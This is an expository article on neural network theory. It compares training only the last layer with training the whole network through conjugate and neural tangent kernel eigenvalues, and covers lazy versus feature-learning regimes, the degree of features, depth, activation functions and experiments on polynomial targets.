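# Training only the last layer versus training the whole network: which features each learns first

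## What it means to train the last layer or the whole network

An artificial neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and the last layer produces the prediction. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions on a set of examples come close to the right answers. The usual procedure, gradient descent, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the error fastest.

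The same procedure can adjust only the last layer while all the earlier layers stay fixed, which takes much less computation. Theorists study this case because they can solve it, and practitioners use it when they start from a large network that someone else has already trained.

Yang and Salman (2019) argued in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks* that training only the last layer is better for learning simple features and training every layer is better for learning complex ones. A feature here is a function of the input that a network can compute and use for its prediction, such as the product of two input values. Whether the claim holds depends on what "complex" means, how much the hidden layers change during training, and what the frozen layers contain.

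### A small network and three ways to train it

Take a network with a single hidden layer. The input x is a list of d numbers. The hidden layer has m units, and each unit forms its own weighted sum of the inputs, then puts out that sum if it is positive and zero if it is not (a rule called ReLU). Write h1(x), ..., hm(x) for the outputs of these units. The final layer, or readout, adds them up with weights of its own:

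f(x) = v1 h1(x) + v2 h2(x) + ... + vm hm(x)

With 10 inputs and 100 hidden units, the hidden layer has 1,000 weights and the readout has 100. A deeper network has more hidden layers before the readout, but the readout is still linear.

In last-layer training on random frozen layers, the 1,000 hidden weights keep their random initial values and only the 100 readout weights change. This is ordinary linear regression on 100 fixed functions of the input, so training can only adjust how much each function contributes to the output.

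Full training updates all 1,100 weights and can happen in either a lazy or a feature-learning regime. In the lazy regime, each hidden weight moves so little that the hidden units' outputs are nearly the same after training as before. In the feature-learning regime, also called the rich regime, the hidden units change substantially to suit the task.

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) named the lazy regime and illustrated how it differs from training that changes the hidden weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a network of 200 hidden units on two-dimensional inputs. The target was a network with three hidden units, so the trained network had three correct directions to find in the input plane. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its hidden weights grew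 and clustered around those directions. When the output was multiplied by 30, the error still fell, but the hidden weights barely moved.

It is tempting to treat the lazy regime as last-layer training under another name, since the hidden layer hardly changes in either. They differ, though. In the lazy regime a thousand hidden weights each shift a little, and the shifts add up to a large change in the output. Near the starting weights, which we can call θ0, the output is almost exactly a straight-line function of the weights:

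f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + ∇f(x; θ0) · (θ − θ0)

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. It depends on x but stays fixed during training, so the lazy network is also a linear regression on fixed functions. It uses 1,100 functions instead of 100, and the extra 1,000 come from the hidden layer. Yang and Salman compared these two linear regressions theoretically, and their comparison does not cover the feature-learning regime.

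It is not entirely clear how much the regime matters in practice. Chizat and colleagues trained widened image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% when forced into the lazy regime. For a ResNet, the figures were 91.0% and 56.7%. But the lazy networks fitted only 55% to 61% of their training examples, so much of the gap reflects a badly conditioned optimization problem, and the comparison is weaker evidence about the quality of what a lazy network learns. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, found that the better regime depended on the architecture. Their convolutional networks did better on CIFAR-10 with feature learning, while fully connected networks, in which every unit receives every output of the previous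 layer, generally did better with lazy training.

### What decides between lazy training and feature learning

A rough calculation shows how large width and a large output scale, two of the causes of the lazy regime, let a network learn while each hidden unit barely changes. Suppose the network divides the sum over its m hidden units by √m, which keeps the output at a reasonable size at the start, and then multiplies the result by an output scale s. Training has to change the output by about 1. If every hidden unit contributes a change of size δ in a helpful direction, the output changes by s × m × δ / √m, or s√m × δ. Each unit therefore needs to change by only about 1/(s√m), which approaches zero as m or s grows.

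Geiger and colleagues checked this on deeper networks by varying the output scale s over eleven orders of magnitude at several widths m. When they plotted test error against s√m, the curves for different widths coincided, so the boundary between the regimes is at an output scale proportional to 1/√m.

Dividing by m instead of √m cancels the factor of √m, so each unit has to change by a fixed amount however wide the network is. Width alone therefore does not make a network lazy. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that as the width goes to infinity, any scaling of the weights and learning rate that trains stably and makes progress leads either to hidden layers that change or to a fixed linear regression of the kind described above, but never to both. The default scaling in common software leads to the fixed regression. At finite width the change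 between the two behaviours is gradual, and Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, describes how real networks move smoothly from one to the other as a single measure of "richness" varies.

The size of the initial weights has much the same effect as the output scale. In a three-layer ReLU network without added constants, doubling every weight multiplies the output by eight, so larger initial weights tend to make training lazier, provided the initial output does not become too large. *Get rich quick* (2024) shows that the relative size of different layers' weights also matters, and can make a network lazy or rich even when its weights are small overall.

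That leaves the learning rate, the size of each training step. In *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020) found three ranges of learning rate. Here, C is the curvature of the error surface at the start of training, meaning how sharply it bends.

| Learning rate | What happens |
|---|---|
| below 2/C | training is lazy, at least early on |
| from 2/C to a maximum (about 12/C for ReLU networks) | the error first rises, the curvature falls, then training settles |
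| above the maximum | training diverges |

In the middle range of learning rates, a network leaves the lazy regime even if its width and initial weights would have kept it there, and this is often where Lewkowycz and colleagues saw the best test performance. Anyone who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may therefore be moving the network out of the regime that the theory describes. Yang and Salman note in a footnote that a learning rate above their theoretical limit need not make training fail and may only mean that the network no longer follows the lazy theory. Initialization scale, learning rate and width act together, so *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) places the boundary of the lazy regime in the relationship between them.

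### What "complex" means

This literature mainly measures a function's complexity by its degree, which is easiest to define when every input variable is +1 or −1. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) proves that any function of such variables can be written in exactly one way as a sum of products of distinct variables, each product with its own coefficient. The degree of a term is the number of variables in it, and the degree of a function is the highest degree among its terms.

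The majority of three bits makes a good example. It is +1 when at least two of the bits are +1, and −1 otherwise, and its expansion is

maj(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3) / 2

For the input (1, 1, −1) this gives (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/2 = 1, as it should. The function has three terms of degree 1 and one of degree 3, so its degree is 3. Measured by squared coefficients, degree 1 contributes 3/4 of the total and degree 3 contributes 1/4.

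So a network that has learned only the simple part, (x1 + x2 + x3)/2, has an average squared error of 1/4. It still classifies all eight inputs correctly, because the simple part has the right sign on each of them. Its accuracy is therefore perfect even though it hasn't learned the complex feature at all. Experiments can disagree about what a network has left to learn simply because one measures accuracy and another measures squared error.

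Another measure counts the input directions a function depends on. A function depends on one direction if a single weighted sum of the inputs is enough to compute it. Majority is the sign of x1 + x2 + x3, so one direction suffices, and by this count it is no more complex than x1 alone. By degree it is as complex as the product x1x2x3. With real-valued inputs that product needs three directions. (On bits the count is slipperier, because the number of −1s also determines the product, and one can read that number off the sum.)

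Another property is smoothness, or how little the output changes when the input changes slightly. For functions of bits, it is usually measured by average sensitivity, the expected number of bits whose flipping would flip the output. A formula in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) implies that average sensitivity is the average degree of the function's terms, with each term weighted by its squared coefficient. For three-bit majority, it is 1 × 3/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 1.5.

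Smoothness and degree thus tend to agree, but they can differ greatly. Majority over 101 bits has degree 101, but its average sensitivity is only about 8 because a single vote rarely decides the outcome. The product of nine bits has degree 9 and average sensitivity 9, since flipping any bit flips the result. Majority is therefore far more complex than the product by degree but slightly simpler by smoothness, so a claim that a network "prefers simple features" is incomplete without the measure used. *Neural Redshift* (2024), which applies several complexity measures to the functions that networks compute, notes that the measures have different scales and no comparable units.

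### Kernels: the CK and the NTK

Last-layer training and lazy full training are both linear regressions on fixed functions, and the kernel determines how such a regression learns. The kernel measures the similarity of two inputs, and is large when the fixed functions have similar values on both. When training corrects the prediction at one input, the prediction at another input changes in proportion to the kernel between them.

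For last-layer training the fixed functions are the outputs of the last hidden layer at its random starting weights. Write h(x) for the list of those outputs. The similarity function is the conjugate kernel, or CK:

CK(x, x′) = h(x) · h(x′)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Some authors call the same object the NNGP kernel or the random-feature kernel.

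For lazy full training the fixed functions are the responses of the output to every weight in the network, which is to say the gradient at the start. The corresponding similarity function is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK:

NTK(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ0) · ∇f(x′; θ0)

For a finite network, both depend on the random starting weights. With suitable scaling, each converges to a fixed function as the hidden layers get wider.

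The response of the output to a readout weight is just the output of the hidden unit it multiplies. So the NTK contains the CK as one of its parts, and the rest comes from the hidden layers. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, write out the two parts for a wide ReLU network with one hidden layer. For inputs of length 1 whose angle has cosine c, and with their choice of initial weights, the parts are

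- from the readout: [c(π − arccos c) + √(1 − c²)] / π
- from the hidden layer: c(π − arccos c) / 2π

For two identical inputs, the readout part of the kernel is 1 and the hidden part is 1/2. For two perpendicular inputs, the readout part is about 0.32 and the hidden part is zero. Perpendicular inputs therefore keep about 32% of the similarity of identical inputs under last-layer training, compared with about 21% under lazy full training. Training the hidden layer makes the kernel fall off faster as inputs become less alike.

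### Why a large eigenvalue means fast learning

A kernel also acts on functions. Take a feature u, multiply u(x′) by the kernel between x and x′, and average over all inputs x′. For certain features, called eigenfunctions of the kernel, the result is the same feature times a constant L, called the eigenvalue. Yang and Salman proved that when the inputs are uniformly random bits and the network is fully connected, the products of distinct variables are eigenfunctions of both the CK and the NTK. The eigenvalue depends only on the number of variables in the product, called its degree, so x1x2 has the same eigenvalue as x5x9. On such data, each kernel therefore learns all products of the same degree at the same speed, which is why degree has become the natural measure in this theory.

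One step of last-layer training shows how the eigenvalue sets the speed. Let the error e(x) be the current prediction minus the right answer, and let the loss be the average of e(x)² over all inputs.

1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the readout weights is 2 times the average of e(x′) h(x′).
2. A step at learning rate a therefore changes the readout weights by −2a times that average.
3. The prediction at x is the readout weights times h(x), so it changes by −2a times the average of h(x) · h(x′) e(x′). The product h(x) · h(x′) is the CK.
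4. If the error consists of an eigenfunction with eigenvalue L, the average in step 3 equals L e(x). The new error is e(x) − 2aL e(x), or (1 − 2aL) e(x).

Each further step multiplies by the same factor, so after t steps what remains of the error on that feature is

(1 − 2aL)^t

of the original. An error that mixes several eigenfunctions splits into separate pieces, and each piece shrinks at its own rate without affecting the others. For lazy full training the derivation is the same with the gradient in place of h(x) and the NTK in place of the CK.

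For example, suppose a = 1 and two features have eigenvalues 0.4 and 0.004. After ten steps, the error on the first feature has dropped to about a ten-millionth of its starting value, while 92% of the error on the second remains. Reducing the second feature's error to 2% of its starting value takes about 500 steps.

Raising the learning rate can't make up for a slow feature's small eigenvalue, because the largest eigenvalue limits how high the rate can go. The factor 1 − 2aL has to stay between −1 and 1 for every feature or the error grows, so a must stay below 1/L for the largest eigenvalue. (Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same limit, written as 2/C, where C is the curvature, measured by the largest eigenvalue of the NTK. The factor of 2 appears because their loss is half the squared error.) How fast a slow feature can be learned therefore depends on its eigenvalue relative to the largest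 one.

The formula assumes very wide networks and, strictly, unlimited data. Cao and colleagues proved a version for networks of finite width and finite training sets. Their result covers inputs spread evenly over a sphere, where polynomials called spherical harmonics take the place of the products. They showed that training learns lower-degree features faster, and that learning these features takes fewer examples and a narrower network.

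In the feature-learning regime, the formula fails because the NTK changes during training. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel for Linear-Width Neural Networks*, point out that the NTK at each moment still sets how fast each piece of the error shrinks. In their small simulations, a few large eigenvalues separated from the rest during training, and the corresponding eigenvectors predicted the training labels well. A feature that starts with a small eigenvalue may acquire a large one, so the initial kernel no longer determines the order of learning.

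### Learned first, or learned best

Finding out whether a network learns simple or complex features first takes different evidence from finding out which it learns best in the end. Under a fixed kernel, the eigenvalues directly determine the order in which features are learned within one training run. They don't determine the differences in error that remain when training stops, because by the formula above, the error on every feature with a positive eigenvalue goes to zero given unlimited data and time. Those differences come from a limited training set, number of steps or width.

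Yang and Salman tested their claim by recording the lowest error that each network reached, at any point in training, on examples outside the training set. This is evidence about which procedure learns a given feature better, but not about which feature each procedure learns first. For example, both procedures might learn a degree-1 feature long before a degree-3 one, and full training might still reach a lower error on both.

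## How training every layer shifts weight towards complex features

In the lazy regime, comparing last-layer training with full training means comparing the eigenvalues of two fixed kernels, the CK and the NTK. A feature's complexity here means its degree. For a network with one hidden ReLU layer and no biases (constants added to a unit's weighted sum), the eigenvalues can be compared in a few lines of algebra.

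### Getting the NTK from the CK

Scale every input to length 1, and let c be the cosine of the angle between two inputs. For lists of ±1 bits, c is the share of positions where the two lists agree minus the share where they differ. Both kernels depend on the inputs only through c. The CK is the readout part from the previous section:

CK(c) = [√(1 − c²) + c(π − arccos c)] / π

The NTK adds a part from the hidden layer. If a hidden unit with readout weight v is on, meaning its weighted sum is positive, a small increase in its weight on the input variable xi changes the network's output by v × xi times that increase. If the unit is off, the output doesn't change. Multiplying these responses for two inputs x and x′ and adding over all the input variables gives v² times x · x′ for a unit that is on for both inputs, and zero for any other unit. Since x · x′ = c, the hidden part is proportional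 to c times the share of units that are on for both inputs.

That share is (π − arccos c)/2π: half the units when the inputs are identical, a quarter when they are perpendicular, none when they are opposite. Differentiating the CK gives the same expression times 2, because the terms with square roots cancel:

CK′(c) = (π − arccos c) / π

With the scaling of weights that Yang and Salman use, the constants match, and up to a common factor

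NTK(c) = CK(c) + c CK′(c)

For networks with one hidden layer and no biases, the relation holds for any activation function (the rule that turns a unit's weighted sum into its output), not only ReLU. Simon, Anand and DeWeese (2021) proved this in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel*.

To see what this does to each degree, write the CK as a sum of powers, a0 + a1c + a2c² + and so on. Differentiating akc^k and multiplying by c gives k akc^k. Adding the original term gives

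coefficient of c^k in the NTK = (k + 1) ak

So training the hidden layer as well leaves the constant term alone, doubles the linear term, triples the quadratic term and multiplies the term of degree 6 by seven. (The exact factor depends on the scale of the initial weights. The choice of Cao and colleagues, behind the formulas in the previous section, halves the hidden part, and the factor becomes 1 + k/2.)

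### How much weight each degree gets

Powers of c correspond to degrees of features. For d bits, c is the average of xi × xi′ over the d positions, so c² is the average of xixj × xi′xj′ over all pairs of positions. When d is large, nearly every pair consists of two different positions, so c² is made up almost entirely of products of two distinct variables. In the same way c^k is made up almost entirely of products of k distinct variables. There are about d^k/k! such products and they share the coefficient ak equally, so each has an eigenvalue of about

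k! ak / d^k

Yang and Salman's fractional variance of degree k is the sum of the eigenvalues of all the products of degree k, divided by the total for all degrees. They proved that, as d grows, it approaches ak divided by the sum of all the coefficients, and that this limit is the same for random bits, points spread evenly over a sphere and Gaussian inputs. For the CK, it also describes the random function that an untrained wide network computes: it is the expected share of that function's variance that comes from terms of degree k.

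Expanding the ReLU formula gives the coefficients:

CK(c) = 1/π + c/2 + c²/2π + c⁴/24π + c⁶/80π + ...

The CK's coefficients add up to CK(1) = 1, and the NTK's add up to 2. The NTK's share at degree k is therefore the CK's coefficient multiplied by (k + 1)/2.

| Degree | CK coefficient | Share of CK | Factor k + 1 | Share of NTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 1/π | 31.8% | 1 | 15.9% |
| 1 | 1/2 | 50.0% | 2 | 50.0% |
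| 2 | 1/2π | 15.9% | 3 | 23.9% |
| 4 | 1/24π | 1.3% | 5 | 3.3% |
| 6 | 1/80π | 0.4% | 7 | 1.4% |
| 8 and above | | 0.5% | 9 or more | 5.5% |

The NTK has a larger share than the CK from degree 2 upwards, and about ten times the CK's share from degree 8 upwards. The two tie at degree 1. The CK, which describes last-layer training, has the larger share only for the constant function, so for this network the "simple features" half of the claim holds only for that function.

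Training every layer multiplies the CK's weight at degree k by k + 1. This raises the total weight by a factor of 1 + A, where A is the average degree of the CK's weight. The share of degree k therefore changes by a factor of (k + 1)/(1 + A), which is above 1 only for degrees above A. The break-even point is the average degree, which for ReLU is CK′(1) = 1. An activation function with a higher average has a higher break-even point, so full training can reduce the share of weight on nontrivial features.

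The table has no rows for degrees 3, 5 and 7 because their coefficients are zero. ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2, and only the linear term changes sign with z, so the network cannot build an odd product of three or more variables. In the lazy regime, neither procedure can learn x1x2x3 with this network. On the three-bit majority function, both would learn only the linear part, (x1 + x2 + x3)/2, however long they trained. Adding biases to the hidden layer or adding a second hidden layer removes this limitation.

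Biases also change the shares. *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (Murray, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives formulas for the NTK's coefficients at any depth and for a wide range of activation functions. In its example of a one-layer ReLU network with a bias, the NTK has 43.9% of its weight on degree 0, 33.3% on degree 1 and 15.9% on degree 2. The bias adds only to the constant term, so it raises degree 0's share but leaves the ratio between degrees 1 and 2 the same as in the table above.

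### What the shares mean for learning times

With 128 input bits, the constant has the largest eigenvalue in both kernels, about 0.318. Full training doesn't change that term, so the maximum learning rate is about the same for both procedures. At half that rate, by the formula in the previous section, each step multiplies the error on a feature with eigenvalue L by 1 − L/0.318, so the error falls to about 37% of its starting value after roughly 0.318/L steps.

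For a single bit, L is 0.5/128 under the CK and 1/128 under the NTK. For a product of two bits, it is (1/π)/128² and three times that. With small corrections for the finite number of inputs, the times are:

| Feature | Last-layer training | Full training (lazy) |
|---|---|---|
| one bit | 81 steps | 41 steps |
| product of two bits | 16,400 steps | 5,500 steps |
| product of four bits | about 260 million steps | about 52 million steps |

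Both procedures learn low-degree features much sooner than high-degree ones. Each extra degree multiplies the training time by a factor of order 128, the number of inputs, while training the whole network speeds up the learning of degree-k features by only a factor of k + 1. Degree 2 therefore takes about 134 times as long as degree 1 when the whole network is trained, compared with about 200 times when only the last layer is. Neither procedure can learn a product of four bits in any ordinary run.

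Full training also learns the single bit, the simpler feature, faster than last-layer training does. The NTK is the CK plus a second kernel whose eigenvalues are never negative, so at equal learning rates, lazy full training cannot be slower than last-layer training on any eigenfunction the two kernels share. Calling last-layer training "better at simple features" therefore cannot mean that it learns them faster.

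The argument for last-layer training has to rest on shares instead of speeds. If training runs until the network fits a finite training set exactly, doubling the whole kernel doesn't change the function that a wide network learns, averaged over random starts. Only the relative sizes of the eigenvalues can then matter, and a kernel with more of its weight on the right degree should need less data. Yang and Salman offer this as a heuristic, without proof. They call fractional variance an "imperfect indicator of performance" and leave a more precise measure to later work. The case for full training on complex features is firmer, since both speeds and shares support it.

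Learning times also depend on where training starts. An ordinary wide network starts as the random function described above, so a network whose target is x1x2 also starts with errors on other features, which training has to remove. Chen, Li and Lin (2024) analysed this effect for lazy full training in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*. The starting function is rough compared with the functions the NTK fits easily, so training removes parts of it very slowly. With n noisy examples spread evenly over a sphere, the squared error falls no faster than about n^(−3/(d+3)), however smooth the target is. At d = 784, the number of pixels in a standard image of a handwritten digit, halving that bound would take 2^262 times as much data.

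Real networks do much better than this on images. One remedy is to start with two identical copies of the network and subtract one's output from the other's, so the starting output is zero. In simulations with 5 and 10 inputs, Chen and colleagues found that the error then fell faster as the training set grew. But practitioners mostly don't use this remedy, so Chen and colleagues also take the result as a sign that NTK theory leaves out something important about why networks work.

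### Evidence for the predicted order

Cao and colleagues tested the order in which full training learns features. They trained both layers of a ReLU network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 points from a sphere in ten dimensions. The target combined three spherical harmonics, with degrees 1, 2 and 4. Spherical harmonics are the eigenfunctions for a sphere, and they left out degree 3 because its eigenvalue is zero. The error on degree 1 disappeared first, then degree 2, then degree 4. The order stayed the same when they gave the higher degrees larger coefficients, and when they used three uneven distributions of inputs, for which the harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions.

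This supports the prediction that full training learns low degrees first. It does not test whether that bias is smaller than in last-layer training, since Cao and colleagues did not also train with the hidden layer frozen.

Bowman and Montúfar (2022), in *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks*, proved that, at least early in training, a network learns the features in this order beyond its training examples too. The error on each eigenfunction of the NTK, averaged over all possible inputs, shrinks at nearly the rate set by its eigenvalue. Their proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks (in which a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it), but it requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. Slow features need a guarantee that covers more training time, and doubling that time requires about 16 times the width and 4 times the data.

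### Other activation functions

Which features count as simple can depend on the activation function. Yang and Salman proved a general but weak form of simplicity bias for fully connected networks of any depth whose inputs are random bits. Under both the CK and the NTK, eigenvalues never increase with degree among the even degrees (0, 2, 4, ...) or among the odd degrees (1, 3, 5, ...). The theorem does not cover comparisons between an even degree and an odd one.

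An odd power of c adds weight only to products of odd degree, and more to each low-degree product than to each high-degree one. Even powers work the same way for even degrees. The power c³, for example, is an average over ordered triples of positions. Because any bit squared is 1, a triple such as (1, 5, 5) reduces to x1. With 128 bits, 382 triples reduce to x1, only 6 give x1x2x3, and none gives a product of two variables.

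The error function erf, a smooth S-shaped activation, gives the clearest exceptions. Without biases, an erf network has eigenvalues of zero at every even degree. In the lazy regime it can therefore learn x1x2x3 but never the simpler feature x1x2.

Depth and large initial weights can also shrink the differences between the odd eigenvalues. For an erf network with 32 layers on seven input bits, Yang and Salman found a setting in which all the CK's odd eigenvalues are equal. Training only the last layer of that network would learn the product of all seven bits as quickly as a single bit. The only simplicity bias left is the theorem's guarantee that the eigenvalues do not rise with complexity.

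Erf networks are also an exception to the rule that full training gains share on degrees 2 and above and keeps the same share on degree 1. With one hidden layer and no biases, all the CK's weight is on odd degrees, so the average degree A is above 1 and full training must lose share on degree 1. Yang and Salman report that for erf networks the NTK does not always have a larger share than the CK on degrees 1 and above. They could not explain why last-layer training still never outperformed full training in their erf runs.

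Smooth activations usually strengthen the preference for low degrees. In Murray and colleagues' examples, degrees 0 and 1 account for 77% of the NTK's weight for ReLU, 91% for tanh and 99.7% for the sigmoid. At high degrees, the coefficients shrink like k^(−3/2) for ReLU with a bias, but at least exponentially in √k for tanh. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from later work on the NTK, and expects the bias to be stronger with smooth activations, small learning rates and plain stochastic gradient descent. Changing the activation can therefore shift more weight between degrees than switching between last-layer and full training.

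### What extra layers do to the kernels

For a deeper ReLU network without biases, both kernels come from applying the one-layer formula repeatedly. Write K for the function of c that was the CK above, and start with both kernels equal to c. Each hidden layer then updates them:

new CK = K(old CK)

new NTK = new CK + old NTK × K′(old CK)

In the first line, a layer depends on the inputs only through the similarities that the previous layer passes on. In the second line, the new CK comes from training the readout, and the other term carries forward the contributions of all earlier layers. With one hidden layer, the second line reduces to CK(c) + c CK′(c).

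Running the recursion once more and expanding in powers of c gives the shares for two hidden layers:

| Degree | CK, one layer | CK, two layers | NTK, one layer | NTK, two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% | 49.4% | 15.9% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 30.2% | 50.0% | 31.9% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 13.8% | 23.9% | 20.5% |
| 3 | 0% | 2.9% | 0% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 3.8% |

Full training still puts a larger share of the weight on every degree except the constant than last-layer training does. Adding a second hidden layer gives weight to degree 3, which one layer could not represent, and slightly more to degree 4, but reduces the weight on degrees 1 and 2. One hidden layer is therefore better for learning a target of degree 2, and two or more are better for a target of degree 4.

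Yang and Salman found the same pattern across a much larger set of kernels. They computed eigenvalues for 128 input bits, degrees 0 to 8 and depths of 1 to 128 hidden layers. Each degree's fractional variance peaked at a particular depth, and that depth increased with degree. For erf networks, this held within the odd degrees and within the even degrees, and depth had a much stronger effect than for ReLU. The peak was also flatter at higher degrees, so being a few layers away from the best depth reduces the fractional variance less.

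Too much depth hurts because every ReLU layer makes different inputs look more alike. Two perpendicular inputs start with a similarity of 0, and their CK is 0.32, 0.49, 0.60 and 0.68 after one, two, three and four hidden layers. These numbers are also the constant function's share of the CK, which approaches 100% as layers are added. A very deep random network therefore gives its readout little except a constant. In the NTK, by contrast, the constant keeps about a quarter of the weight in the limit of many layers. The rest moves to higher and higher degrees, so the share of any particular degree above 0 still falls towards zero.

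### Few inputs and very high degrees

So far the number of inputs has been large and the degree small. In *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*, Bietti and Bach (2020) instead kept the number of inputs d fixed and let the degree k grow without limit. Their input vectors are spread evenly over a sphere, so the degree is that of a spherical harmonic. On a circle (d = 2), the spherical harmonics of degree k are the waves cos kθ and sin kθ, which oscillate k times around the circle. High-degree functions on a sphere are therefore also less smooth.

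For ReLU networks with at least two hidden layers, they proved that the eigenvalues fall in proportion to

- k^(−d−2) for the CK
- k^(−d) for the NTK

A network with one hidden layer has the same rates on even degrees. Training every layer therefore gains a factor proportional to k² at high degrees, compared with k + 1 in the earlier calculation.

On the circle, the k² comes from the difference between a kink and a jump. Last-layer training combines the outputs of ReLU units, each of which has a kink where the unit switches on. Training the hidden layer adds functions that equal xi when the unit is on and zero otherwise, and these have a jump at the same place. The wave components of a function with a kink shrink like 1/k², and those of a function with a jump shrink like 1/k. A kernel multiplies two such functions together, so its eigenvalues shrink like 1/k⁴ for kinks and 1/k² for jumps.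 These are Bietti and Bach's rates for d = 2.

Their proof works with the kernels themselves and covers any dimension. It depends on how each kernel behaves when the two inputs nearly coincide. If c = 1 − t for a small t, the first term in the CK that is not a whole power of t is proportional to t^(3/2), while in the NTK it is proportional to t^(1/2). Bietti and Bach showed that such a term, t^ν, makes the eigenvalues fall like k^(−d−2ν+1). Taking the derivative CK′ lowers ν by 1, which raises the eigenvalues by a factor proportional to k².

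This agrees with the factor of k + 1 because the powers of c that contribute to a given degree depend on the dimension. Near c = 1, the power c^j is a bump about 1/√j wide in the angle between the inputs. A bump that narrow contains harmonics up to a degree of about √j. In a fixed dimension, harmonics of a high degree k therefore get most of their weight from powers with j around k² or more. Full training multiplies each of those powers by j + 1, which is about k². When the dimension is high and the degree is low, nearly all the weight comes from c^k, so the factor is k + 1.

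*Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) extends the result to smoother versions of ReLU, which raise the positive part of the weighted sum to a power s. The eigenvalues then fall like k^(−d−2s) for the CK and k^(−d−2s+2) for the NTK. Smoother units therefore shrink the eigenvalues at high degrees under both procedures, and full training keeps its k² advantage. The functions that suit the CK have about one more derivative than those that suit the NTK. The paper's error bound falls faster for last-layer training, but only for targets in the CK's smaller class of functions, so last-layer training is better at simple features in the sense that simple means smooth.

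Which of the two cases is closer to practice depends on the data. Yang and Salman argue that the case of high dimension and low degree is closer. With 128 bits, there are already 275,584,033 products of degree 5 or less, many more than the roughly 15 million images in ImageNet, a large standard dataset. A training set of that size could hardly reveal anything about degree 6, let alone the limit of infinite degree. But real images are far from evenly spread, and if they vary in only a few directions, the fixed-dimension result may be the better guide.

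### Do deeper networks learn more complex features?

Yang and Salman concluded that deeper networks learn more complex features, up to the best depth. Bietti and Bach's title says that deep equals shallow. Both statements are correct for lazy training, and they don't conflict because they compare different quantities.

Bietti and Bach compare rates of decay, which ignore constant factors, but depth does change those constants. At high degrees, the CK's eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of layers L, and so do the NTK's after the kernel is rescaled to the same maximum. Yang and Salman measured this kind of shift, but it is small compared with the effect of increasing the degree. With d = 10, doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the high-degree eigenvalues, whereas going from degree k to degree 2k divides them by about 4,000 under the CK and 1,000 under the NTK. The growth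 with L holds only at degrees that are high for the given depth, so it is consistent with each fixed degree having a best depth.

Bietti and Bach's experiments are consistent with this. They used the exact infinite-width kernels to classify MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images. The CK was more accurate than the NTK at every depth from one to four hidden layers. On MNIST, the CK scored 98.60% to 98.67% and the NTK 98.46% to 98.53%. On Fashion-MNIST, the CK scored 90.75% to 90.89% and the NTK 90.50% to 90.65%. Adding layers changed each kernel's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. Bietti and Bach suggest that these tasks may be fairly smooth, in which case the CK's faster decay would help.

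On an artificial target with a sudden jump, in four dimensions, all the kernels improved at similar rates when the fitting procedure could fit the data closely enough. When Bietti and Bach limited how closely it could fit, which imitates a shorter training run, the NTK did better. So last-layer training did slightly better on what may be smooth targets, and full training did better on a rough one when training was limited. But both comparisons used kernels, without training a network.

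Simon, Anand and DeWeese showed that lazy training doesn't need depth when inputs have a fixed length, because a network with a single hidden layer and the right activation function can have exactly the same kernel as a deep network. They designed one such network that closely matched the training and test behaviour of a deep ReLU network. By choosing the activation to suit the task, they also built a single-hidden-layer network that clearly outperformed ReLU networks on a parity problem, in which the answer depends on whether a count is odd or even.

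By the same theorem, the NTK of any network with one hidden layer is also the CK of a network with a different activation function. That function comes from expanding the original activation in Hermite polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial for each degree, and multiplying the coefficient of degree k by √(k + 1). In the infinite-width limit, training only the readout of the new network learns every feature at the same speed as training all the weights of the old one. So in the lazy theory, full training's advantage on complex features is a fixed reweighting of degrees, which frozen layers can reproduce. Any further advantage has to come from hidden features that change during training.

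## Tests on polynomials of known degree

The kernel calculations describe infinitely wide networks. Yang and Salman checked the calculations on real networks by training them on artificial targets whose complexity, measured by degree, they chose.

### The comparison of the two procedures

Each input was a list of 128 random bits. Each target of degree k was a sum of ten randomly chosen products of k distinct bits, with random coefficients scaled so that their squares added up to 1. For any degree above 0, a network that always outputs zero therefore has an average squared error, or loss, of about 1.

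Every hidden layer had 1,000 units. Training ran for 100,000 steps, each on a fresh batch of 1,000 random inputs, so there was no fixed training set to memorize. The loss was measured every 1,000 steps on 10,000 new inputs, and the lowest of the 100 measurements was kept.

The comparison covered degrees 0 to 6, one to five hidden layers, ReLU and erf units, learning rates of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, and several sizes of initial weights and biases. Together these choices give 3,150 settings, five-sixths of them with erf units. Each setting had only one random start, so the overall pattern is much better evidence than any single pair of losses.

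Full training did better on the higher degrees. Last-layer training did meaningfully better only when the target was a constant. The pattern was the same for Gaussian inputs and for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. (A caption in the paper describes last-layer training as better for "low degree" polynomials, but the text names only degree 0.)

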